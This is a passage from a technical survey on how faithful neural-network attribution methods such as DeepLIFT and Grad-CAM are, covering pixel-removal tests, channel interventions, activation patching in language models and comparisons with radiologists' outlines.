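Ranking pixels by absolute score also puts DeepLIFT at a disadvantage, because strong evidence against the class is removed early too, which should raise the logit. This doesn't affect Grad-CAM, whose final ReLU leaves no negative scores. Comparing DeepLIFT with the raw gradient is fairer, because both maps are speckled, and DeepLIFT did better on all three measures in both networks. However, SmoothGrad was slightly better than DeepLIFT over the first 20% and on selectivity.

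### Edited images are unfamiliar

Blacking out random specks can harm a prediction about as much as blacking out the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highest. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, scored 14 attribution methods, an edge detector and a map of random numbers on 15 combinations of dataset and network. They did not include DeepLIFT. With black as the fill, the random map had an average deletion score of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310 and close to the raw gradient's 0.293. A sound test would rank the random map last in all 15 combinations. Deletion did so in 2, insertion into a black image in 11, and insertion into a blurred image in 12.

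Nieradzik and colleagues say the problem is that the edited images are unfamiliar to the network. Training photographs rarely contain many blacked-out patches, and a network may respond to a patch as if it were another object. If deleting pixels only removed evidence, the class probability would never rise, but on average it rose in 35% of the steps.

Insertion is also affected, although its rankings look more stable. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used a ResNet-50's internal representations to measure how far edited images were from ordinary ones. Insertion accumulated 80% of its area under the curve on highly unfamiliar images, and deletion 80% on fairly familiar ones. Changing the fill hardly affected the insertion ranking, but they don't take this as a sign of reliability. Every insertion run begins with an unfamiliar image, so a method does well if it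 quickly makes the image look normal, whatever the fill.

Less disruptive ways of filling in removed pixels avoid some of these problems. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) describes one called ROAD, which estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies photographs altered with editing tools, so it can replace a region with the same region of the original photograph, though few applications have both the edited image and its original.

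Picard and colleagues found that, among the fills they tested, those that removed the most information also produced the least familiar images. Filling the gaps with an image-generating model did not avoid this trade-off. For most of the fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the image contained only the fill. Picard and colleagues propose a fill tailored to each network, an image generated so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero.

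### A fill that matches the reference

The fill can also favour a particular method. In a linear network, replacing the value x_i of pixel i with r_i lowers the output by

w_i · (x_i − r_i)

This is the pixel's DeepLIFT contribution when r is the reference. Removing pixels in DeepLIFT's order therefore gives the best possible deletion score if the test and the method use the same r.

A network that computes y = x₁ + 2·x₂ outputs 5 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. If the test replaces removed inputs with 0, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 2, so the best ranking puts x₁ first. If the fill is −2 instead, the drops are 5 and 6, so x₂ should come first. DeepLIFT produces the first ranking with a reference of 0 and the second with a reference of −2. Each version scores higher than the other when the fill matches its reference, though both describe the network correctly.

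Picard and colleagues prove that gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are optimal for a linear model when the fill is zero. DeepLIFT with a zero reference is also optimal in this case because it gives the same scores as gradient × input. When the test adds random noise to the pixels instead of replacing them, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal because the expected change depends on a pixel's weight rather than its value. On a ResNet-50, the ranking of more than 15 methods in the deletion test also changed considerably with the fill.

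A match between the fill and the reference may have helped DeepLIFT in the 2026 pixel-flipping results. Captum's default reference is zero, which under the usual preprocessing corresponds to the mean colour of the training images, and the test also replaced removed pixels with a mean value. Integrated Gradients started from a black image, and on VGG16 its pixel-flipping scores were worse than the raw gradient's. A fairer comparison would repeat the test with several fills, including some that match neither method's reference.

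### Retraining on the edited images

Hooker and colleagues argued that when a network's score falls on an edited image, nobody can tell whether it fell because the edit removed useful information or because the image was unlike the training data. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network on the result. The test images then resemble the training images, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

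But the new network might use different evidence from the original. Suppose that patches A and B both reveal the class and the original network uses only A. A faithful map highlights A, but when A is removed, the new network can learn to use B and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the map a poor score, even though it correctly showed what the original network used. ROAR measures which pixels can be removed without lowering accuracy after retraining, and it needs a new training run for every method and every fraction of pixels removed.

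*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* warns that deletion scores can depend on the shape of the removed region rather than its content. Retraining can make this problem worse. If a map traces a handwritten digit perfectly, the greyed-out pixels still form the digit, and a retrained network can learn to recognize it.

In Kim and colleagues' retraining tests, DeepLIFT clearly beat a random ranking at choosing which pixels to keep but barely beat it at choosing which to remove. Redundant evidence may explain part of these results, because a network can often classify an image from the pixels that remain.

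### Changing each pixel by one level

Nieradzik and colleagues keep the original network and make the edits almost invisible. They change every pixel value by one level out of 255, in whichever direction increases the network's error:

δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x), with ε = 1/255

Here L is the loss, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. Together these tiny changes usually change the predicted class, and the test skips images where they don't. It then undoes the changes in the order given by the attribution map. With a good map, the probability recovers quickly, so a larger area is better.

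The random map came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. The probability rose or stayed level in 97% of steps. Rankings from different combinations also agreed more than they did for deletion, with an average rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.24. SmoothGrad had the highest average score at 0.562, followed by the raw gradient at 0.544. Four methods related to Grad-CAM came next, just ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.488. Grad-CAM scored 0.477.

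However, the test favours gradients by design. For such small changes, the loss on the altered image is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Undoing the change to pixel i lowers the loss by about ε·|∂L/∂xᵢ|, so the best ranking is close to ranking pixels by absolute gradient. This gives the absolute gradient a built-in advantage, which would also make the rankings more consistent. The test therefore reliably measures sensitivity to tiny changes, but not the contributions that DeepLIFT estimates.

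### How much the metrics disagree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) compared 17 attribution methods, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, using 20 metrics of faithfulness, stability and complexity. It tested whether the metrics agreed on each method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On image classifiers, the metrics agreed this closely on DeepLIFT's rank in only about 27% of cases, and similarly rarely on the ranks of gradient × input and Score-CAM. In one example that the paper plots in detail, the faithfulness metrics also disagreed strongly about Grad-CAM.

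Agreement was much better for DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several references. The choice of a single reference may therefore cause part of the disagreement about DeepLIFT, though Klein and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also tested whether SmoothGrad's averaging makes attribution methods more faithful and found no substantial improvement.

Even insertion and deletion can rank the same method very differently. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports both scores for 200 photographs of birds. Grad-CAM ranked first of nine methods on deletion but sixth on insertion. The comparison is rough because the other eight methods explain different networks.

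The results also vary from one network to another. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested eight methods on six architectures and four datasets, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. The rankings of the methods often differed between these settings, but they were very consistent across saved versions of a network from the same training run, so random error is unlikely to explain the differences. A ranking measured on one network may therefore be reliable for that network but a poor guide to another.

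Some methods avoid gradients and search for the regions that give the best score. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, improved the starting point of such a search. On images that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, this raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. A search can reach a high insertion score by restoring the class through hidden features that played no part in the original prediction.

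## Tests that intervene on hidden channels and activations

Grad-CAM's maps lose more than half their insertion score when researchers switch off the hidden channels that supported the original prediction. A mask optimised directly for insertion loses only about a fifth, so it must restore the class mostly through other channels. Other tests change individual hidden units and compare the effect with the scores that DeepLIFT and related methods assign to those units. DeepLIFT did well in a small test of this kind on handwritten digits. In language models, a plain gradient can miss a large effect almost entirely, and rules close to DeepLIFT's usually do better.

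### How a mask can restore a class by another route

The insertion test doesn't check which hidden features bring the class probability back. Suppose that a network's score for "tiger" is S + T, where channel S responds to stripes and channel T to a certain texture. Mask B below leaves ragged edges that happen to look like the texture:

| Image | S | T | Score | Score with S switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
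| Original photograph | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mask A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mask B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Mask B gets the higher score, even though the original prediction didn't use T at all. Switching off S exposes the difference.

Zhang and McMillan wrote an optimiser that looks for the highest insertion score. It creates five masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. Each value in a mask mixes the original pixel with a solid colour, and gradient descent adjusts these values to raise the logit of the predicted class, leaving the network unchanged. A penalty keeps each mask near its required size, and every mask must contain the smaller ones. The average of the five masks then ranks the pixels.

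The optimiser produced fragmented maps with the highest insertion scores in the study. Zhang and McMillan also ran it on a black image, where it could only draw patterns by mixing black with the fill. They targeted each of 999 ImageNet classes in turn, and VGG16 predicted the target class for 94.7% of them and ResNet50 for 97.1%. The shape of a mask can therefore produce a class prediction without any evidence from a photograph.

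### Removing the channels behind the prediction

To find the channels that supported a prediction, Zhang and McMillan work with the original image and the last convolutional block. They try switching off each channel, keep off the one whose loss lowers the class probability most, and repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. They then rerun the insertion test with this set of channels switched off throughout, and calculate

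ρ = (insertion score without the supporting channels) / (intact insertion score)

If the scores in the tiger example were insertion scores, ρ would be 0 for mask A and 5/6 for mask B. A high ρ is a sign of rerouting. Each image has one set of supporting channels, used for every attribution method.

The results below come from 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion:

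| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 ρ | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.483 | 0.097 | 0.377 | 0.554 | 0.141 | 0.423 |
| Raw gradient | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.257 | 0.125 | 0.350 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 |
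| Optimised mask | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |

The optimised mask had the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores, so a user who ran both tests would have had some warning. But Integrated Gradients shows the opposite pattern without any sign of rerouting, so disagreement between the tests doesn't identify the cause.

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect. On VGG16, ρ was about 0.995 for Grad-CAM and LIFT-CAM and 1.001 for the optimised mask. The drop therefore depends on which channels are switched off rather than how many.

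The original photograph is a benchmark for ρ. By construction, it keeps at most half of its class probability without the supporting channels, so the values for Grad-CAM and LIFT-CAM are close to what one would expect from an ordinary image. These values also depend on the stopping rule. In a separate run on 1,000 images, Zhang and McMillan stopped at 25%, 50% and 75% of the original probability, and Grad-CAM's ρ was 0.246, 0.390 and 0.522, respectively. The optimised mask's ρ was much higher, at 0.726, 0.799 and 0.852, and the gap was similarly wide at two earlier layers.

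A low ρ alone is not enough to recommend a map. Integrated Gradients had the lowest ρ on ResNet50, but its map restored so little of the class score that the score had little room to fall.

### The gap between Grad-CAM and LIFT-CAM

LIFT-CAM, which replaces Grad-CAM's coefficients with DeepLIFT's channel contributions, had a ρ about 0.01 lower in both networks. The difference is probably real even though the 95% confidence intervals overlap, because LIFT-CAM also had the lower ρ in all nine combinations of layer and stopping point that Zhang and McMillan tried on VGG16.

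LIFT-CAM's lower ρ is poor evidence that it is more faithful than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ had an even lower ρ on VGG16, at 0.358, although its coefficients are further than Grad-CAM's from the channels' Shapley values. At the layer that feeds ResNet50's pooling, Grad-CAM's scores before the ReLU are exact, so a lower ρ there can't mean that LIFT-CAM describes the head better.

The ratio can also fall because its denominator rises. Multiplying each method's ρ on VGG16 by its average insertion score gives roughly 0.18 for both. The two methods therefore keep about the same score without the supporting channels, but LIFT-CAM starts from a higher one. The comparison still shows that neither method reroutes nearly as much as the optimised mask. Zhang and McMillan did not test DeepLIFT's own maps.

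### Comparing the hidden activations

Zhang and McMillan also compared the last block's activations during insertion with those on the original photograph. Mean squared error measures how far the values have moved, and cosine similarity ignores changes in overall scale:

| Method | VGG16 error | VGG16 cosine | ResNet50 error | ResNet50 cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.755 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.701 |
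| LIFT-CAM | 0.648 | 0.594 | 0.500 | 0.704 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.173 | 0.260 | 0.817 | 0.485 |
| Optimised mask | 3.619 | 0.344 | 1.494 | 0.592 |

The optimised mask moved the activations furthest, but Integrated Gradients had the lower cosine similarity in both networks. The partly restored images from Integrated Gradients had recovered neither the original features nor the class. Changed activations therefore suggest rerouting only when the class has been recovered.

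To prevent rerouting, Zhang and McMillan filter the gradients that update the mask. Their method, ClipGrad, sets a hidden unit's gradient to zero wherever following it would push the activation further from its value on the original photograph. The strictest version reduced ρ to 0.360 on VGG16 and 0.422 on ResNet50, and black images produced the requested class only 0.1% of the time. Its insertion scores, 0.512 and 0.590, were still higher than those of Grad-CAM and LIFT-CAM.

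ρ can miss a failure, however. A looser version of ClipGrad stops activations from falling below their original values but lets them rise. On VGG16 its ρ was an unremarkable 0.424, yet it produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time.

Zhang and McMillan say that their measures can rank methods but cannot certify that a method is faithful. Every insertion step changes the hidden activations, and no threshold separates harmless changes from harmful ones. ρ also depends on choosing channels greedily at one layer and setting them to zero, which may put the network in a state that no image would produce. Setting the channels to their mean values sometimes gave ratios above 1, and they did not try activations from another image. They demonstrated rerouting only with zero, blurred and solid-colour fills, and only for classifiers that assign one label per image.

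The results were less clear for a vision transformer, where the test masked the image patches that supported the prediction instead of switching off channels. The optimised mask's ratio was 0.453, slightly below the 0.467 for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. The comparison of activations and the test with black images still distinguished the optimised mask.

### Conductance

ρ tests a map of pixels. To test scores for hidden units, one can change the units themselves and check whether the scores predict the effect. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, did this for conductance, which measures how much of the Integrated Gradients attribution passes through a hidden unit h:

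C(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The derivatives are taken at the image x⁰ + α(x − x⁰), which fades from the reference into the actual image as α goes from 0 to 1. The conductances in a layer add up to the change in the output, as DeepLIFT's contributions do.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the chain rule removes the sum over pixels:

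C(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

One can therefore fade the image in by small steps, multiply each change in h by the gradient at that point, and add up the products. This applies Integrated Gradients to the hidden layer, along the path the activations take as the image fades in.

Conductance and DeepLIFT can disagree because DeepLIFT ignores everything between the two endpoints. Consider

y = ReLU(u + v − 0.75)

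As the image fades in, u rises steadily from 0 to 1, while v rises to 0.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. The final output is 0.25. Conductance assigns 0.625 to u and −0.375 to v. DeepLIFT assigns 0.25 to u and nothing to v, because v ends where it started. Resetting v to its reference value would not change the output, so DeepLIFT's attribution is better for this image. Conductance describes how the output changed over a series of images that the user may not care about.

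Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet photographs with GoogLeNet, a network in the Inception family. They switched off high-scoring filters one at a time and correlated each filter's score with the fall in the logit:

| Score | Correlation with the fall in the logit |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

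Internal influence averages the gradient along the fading path but does not multiply it by the change in activation.

Dhamdhere and colleagues discount gradient × activation's lead because switching off one filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient. The test also sets filters to zero, which is the implicit reference of gradient × activation, whereas conductance measures changes from the activations on a reference image. Both points are fair, but gradient × activation still better predicted the effect of setting a single filter to zero.

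They then switched off several filters together in order of conductance. Switching off an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters changed the prediction, and no image needed more than 16. When they ranked filters by internal influence instead, switching off the top ten changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images. They did not report this figure for gradient × activation, which would have been the more demanding comparison.

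Conductance did best in another experiment, which used each method to choose filters for a new classifier. In four tasks with five classes each, five filters chosen by conductance gave an average accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 56.9% for gradient × activation. With 20 filters the gap was smaller, at 87.8% against 84.4%. This shows that the filters conductance chooses can identify a class, but not that GoogLeNet used them to do so.

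### DeepLIFT's scores for hidden units

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a small MNIST network. In each of its two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of units whose activations differed most from their reference values on a black image, and reset them all to those values. They then compared the resulting change in the output with the sum of the units' DeepLIFT scores.

DeepLIFT and conductance are guaranteed to predict the total change correctly when every unit in the layer goes back to its reference value. They have no such guarantee for a subset, so this test can detect credit that went to the wrong units. The table gives the average absolute error, for which lower is better:

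| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in the fully connected layers | 422.2 | 145.7 |

RevealCancel cut the error by 43% in the second layer, but this result does not extend to Captum, which provides only the Rescale rule. With Rescale alone, DeepLIFT was no better than a plain gradient multiplied by the difference in activation, which fits the earlier finding that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the plain gradient may do much worse on other networks.

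DeepLIFT was also faster. It took about 15 seconds, while conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 with 100, though better batching could have reduced conductance's times. Shrikumar and colleagues still hesitate to recommend DeepLIFT in every case, because it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function.

### Replacing activations in language models

Researchers often intervene on language models' hidden activations in a similar way, called activation patching. They run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as which of two people gives the other a drink. They then copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, recompute everything after it, and record the change in the output. The component is typically a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between words).

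Each component needs its own run, which becomes expensive in large models. For a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

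where a and a′ are the component's activations on the two prompts. Apart from its sign, this is the gradient × difference from reference in the MNIST test, with the second prompt as the reference.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which this estimate can miss an important component. The first is saturation in attention. A key is the vector that determines how strongly a word attracts attention, and when only one key changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid of a score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is nearly flat. If the patch lowers the score to 0, the weight falls by 0.498, but the fall estimated from the gradient is only 0.015.

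To correct this, they recompute the attention weights with the patched activation and use the gradient only for the layers after that. This correction resembles DeepLIFT's Rescale rule because it replaces a slope with an actual difference at one nonlinearity. Applying it to all attention components together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a component might raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the correct value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute estimates. When the blocked layer is the one responsible for the −9,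 the estimate is 10, the direct effect.

On Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed to find the most important components and confirm their effects by activation patching. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives that did not use gradients, and the corrections improved it further. This is good evidence for using attribution patching to shortlist components, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes, because they were not compared with the measured ones.

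Activation patching is also an imperfect standard. Later layers sometimes compensate for a change, so patching a component that contributed a lot to the original output may have only a small effect.

### Relevance rules instead of gradients

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass but different backward rules.

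Several of these rules match DeepLIFT with a reference of zero. Many language models use the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that computes z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. RelP treats Φ(z) as a constant, so the coefficient is Φ(z). This equals the output divided by the input, which is also the Rescale multiplier for a reference of zero. Where a model multiplies two quantities, RelP gives each factor half of the product, as MambaLIFT does when both references are zero. For linear layers, RelP uses the ordinary signed weights, which avoids the problem of the LRP rules that follow only positive contributions and ignore the later layers.

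But RelP measures its coefficients from zero and then multiplies them by the difference between two prompts. DeepLIFT would use the second prompt as the reference for both. If a patch moves the input of a single GELU from −0.75 to 2, its output rises by 2.12. The three estimates are:

| Coefficient | Value | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at −0.75 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| RelP | 0.227 | 0.62 |
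| DeepLIFT between the two prompts | 0.773 | 2.12 |

DeepLIFT is exact for a single unit by design, but it can still divide credit wrongly among the components of a whole network. Jafari and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT.

They compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must work out who receives an object. The table gives correlations with the measured effects for four of the eight models. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and the MLPs are the fully connected parts of each layer. AP stands for attribution patching:

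| Model | Residual stream, AP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, AP | Attention, RelP | MLPs, AP | MLPs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was attention in GPT-2 Small. Gains for attention were generally smaller, perhaps because Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for it. RelP did much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, though one model can't show whether size was the reason. Correlation also doesn't measure the scale of the estimates, so RelP could halve every effect and still have a correlation of 1.

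### Measuring the error that remains

A rule that corrects only the nonlinearity next to a component may leave most of the error in place. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of attribution patching into a curvature term and a remainder:

error = ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in activation, and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the nonlinearity's curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

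Zhang and Wang instead compute the downstream curvature and add the missing term. For an output of 2a − a², a patch from a = 0 to a = 1 has a true effect of 1. The gradient estimate is 2 and the curvature term is −1, so the corrected estimate is exactly 1. For large changes, they divide the patch into several steps and correct each one. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The size of the curvature term relative to the original estimate also shows which components need correcting, so users can limit the extra computation to those.

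The errors are also systematic, so they can be reduced with less computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on similar prompts. They measure a small sample of components by activation patching and add the sample's median error to every estimate they have not checked. For example, if the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, they add 0.2.

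On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Because the errors recur, averaging over many prompts does not remove them. When the model had to complete factual statements, corrections learned from a few earlier prompts cut the error of the averages by 75–79%. Zhang and colleagues project that learning these corrections saves more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts.

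## Agreement with experts, other methods and other models

Grad-CAM's maps generally match radiologists' outlines better than DeepLIFT's do, but the outlines mark where disease is, and the network may have used something else. Agreement between methods or between networks is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods or networks can share an error or disagree when both are right. Researchers have tried to increase all three kinds of agreement. The best evidence that this can improve faithfulness is that averaging the maps of several methods slightly improved scores on a pixel-removal test.

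### Radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. The networks detected ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, in X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. Two radiologists outlined the findings in the test images, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how closely experts agree.

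The researchers turned each map into a region by keeping the scores above a threshold, and compared the region with the first two radiologists' outline. Overlap is the area shared by the region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover. Hit rate is the share of images in which the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline. A result can be good on one measure and poor on the other. One map had an overlap of 0.078 but scored a hit, while one benchmark radiologist's outline had an overlap of 0.682 but the point chosen to represent the finding was a miss.

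Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally did best, but its average overlap was 26.6% lower than the benchmark radiologists', according to the preprint, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. For lung lesions the overlap was 76.2% lower, but Grad-CAM beat the radiologists by 56.1% for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces.

The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM's grid had only 14 × 14 cells, while the X-rays were about 2,000 pixels wide. A map centred on the right spot has an overlap of only 0.25 if it covers the whole lesion and three times as much area around it.

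DeepLIFT's scores are harder to interpret. Before measuring overlap, Saporta and colleagues blurred its maps with a box filter of size 50, which they had tuned on separate images. The overlap score therefore applies to a smoothed version of DeepLIFT. They did not blur the maps for the hit rate, which depends only on the highest-scoring pixel. If 100 pixels inside the outline score 1 each and one pixel outside scores 2, the map counts as a miss even though 98% of the total score is inside the outline.

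### Why the scores are ambiguous

As in the mammography audit, a low score may mean that the network relied on something other than the disease or that the map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that both can be true.

Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show how hard it is to tell whether disagreement with experts comes from the attribution method or from the network's use of other evidence. The network detected these devices almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect), but Grad-CAM's overlap was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. The grid may have been too coarse to trace a thin tube, or the network may have used other signs that a patient was seriously ill. Saporta and colleagues scored only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, which excludes missed findings but not correct detections based on shortcuts.

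Grad-CAM is exact at the layer that feeds a DenseNet's pooling, which narrows the possible causes of a poor overlap there a little. The cause would be the evidence the network used, the coarse grid, or earlier layers that had spread information across the image.

High scores are ambiguous too. The heart is in much the same place in every frontal X-ray, so a fixed map that ignored both the image and the network could score well on enlarged hearts. It also isn't obvious which pixels a faithful map should highlight when the evidence is something missing. For example, radiologists recognise a collapsed lung partly by the absence of normal lung texture near the chest wall.

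An overlap score therefore depends on the network's accuracy, the map's faithfulness and how the radiologists tend to draw outlines. Even for enlarged hearts, their best result, the benchmark radiologists' overlap averaged only 0.720.

### Other medical comparisons

Systematic medical comparisons are scarce, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis. *Comparing Radiologists' Gaze and Saliency Maps Generated by Interpretability Methods* (Lanfredi et al., 2022) used eye tracking instead of outlines to record where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. It compared their gaze with Grad-CAM's maps, using measures that correct for people's tendency to look at certain places in any image. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists about as well as they matched one another. This supports using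 Grad-CAM to imitate a radiologist's gaze, but the network may have used a region for different reasons than the radiologists did, or Grad-CAM may have marked as suspicious places that people check only to rule something out.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* shows that a map can look right and still do badly on a test of the network's output. One of its tests on chest X-rays keeps a growing fraction of the image, chosen by the map, and measures the area under the curve of the prediction score:

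| Map | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.711 |
| Random mask | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |

Grad-CAM scored below a random mask, although its maps looked more focused than those of the top-scoring methods. The study advises caution about the measure, since another version of the test agreed better with how the maps looked. A random mask keeps pixels from every part of the X-ray, which may preserve more of the overall picture than a compact patch does. These results do not include DeepLIFT.

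In their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal validity from causability. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted tissue changes the prediction, and causability if it helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding. If a network depends on the edge of a slide, a map that highlights the edge may have causal validity without causability. They argue that clinicians need both before they can trust a model, but agreement with experts addresses only causability.

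### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

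Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two methods have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement also requires a feature to hold the same position in both lists. If one method's top three are A, B, C and another's are B, A, D, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Other measures also compare the signs of the attributions, or compare the order of features the user selects.

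Some agreement is inevitable when there are few features. On COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Pairs of random rankings would average about 0.71.

They tested six methods, but not DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM. On tabular data, the raw gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This is expected because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second, like DeepLIFT, measures contribution, the same distinction as in the earlier example of the two investments.

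On photographs classified by a ResNet-18, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.90. But both scored whole patches instead of pixels and fit a simple model to the network's outputs with different patches hidden. Their agreement may come from these similarities, and does not make them more likely to be right than the methods that disagreed.

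Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Disagreement caused by the reference

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from using different references. As shown earlier, changing the reference can reverse a ranking even when both sets of contributions are correct. But a feature's contributions under the two references can still be perfectly correlated across cases. For example, if y = x₁ + x₂ and the averages of x₁ and x₂ are 0 and 2, switching the reference from zeros to these averages subtracts 2 from the contribution of x₂ in every case.

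Koenen and Wright generated tabular data in which every feature had a known effect and trained 200 networks for each setting. For each feature, they correlated each method's attributions with the true effects over 1,000 test cases. DeepLIFT did well when its reference was each feature's average. With the RevealCancel rule, it did especially well on binary and categorical features. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad did badly, with correlations often close to zero and sometimes negative.

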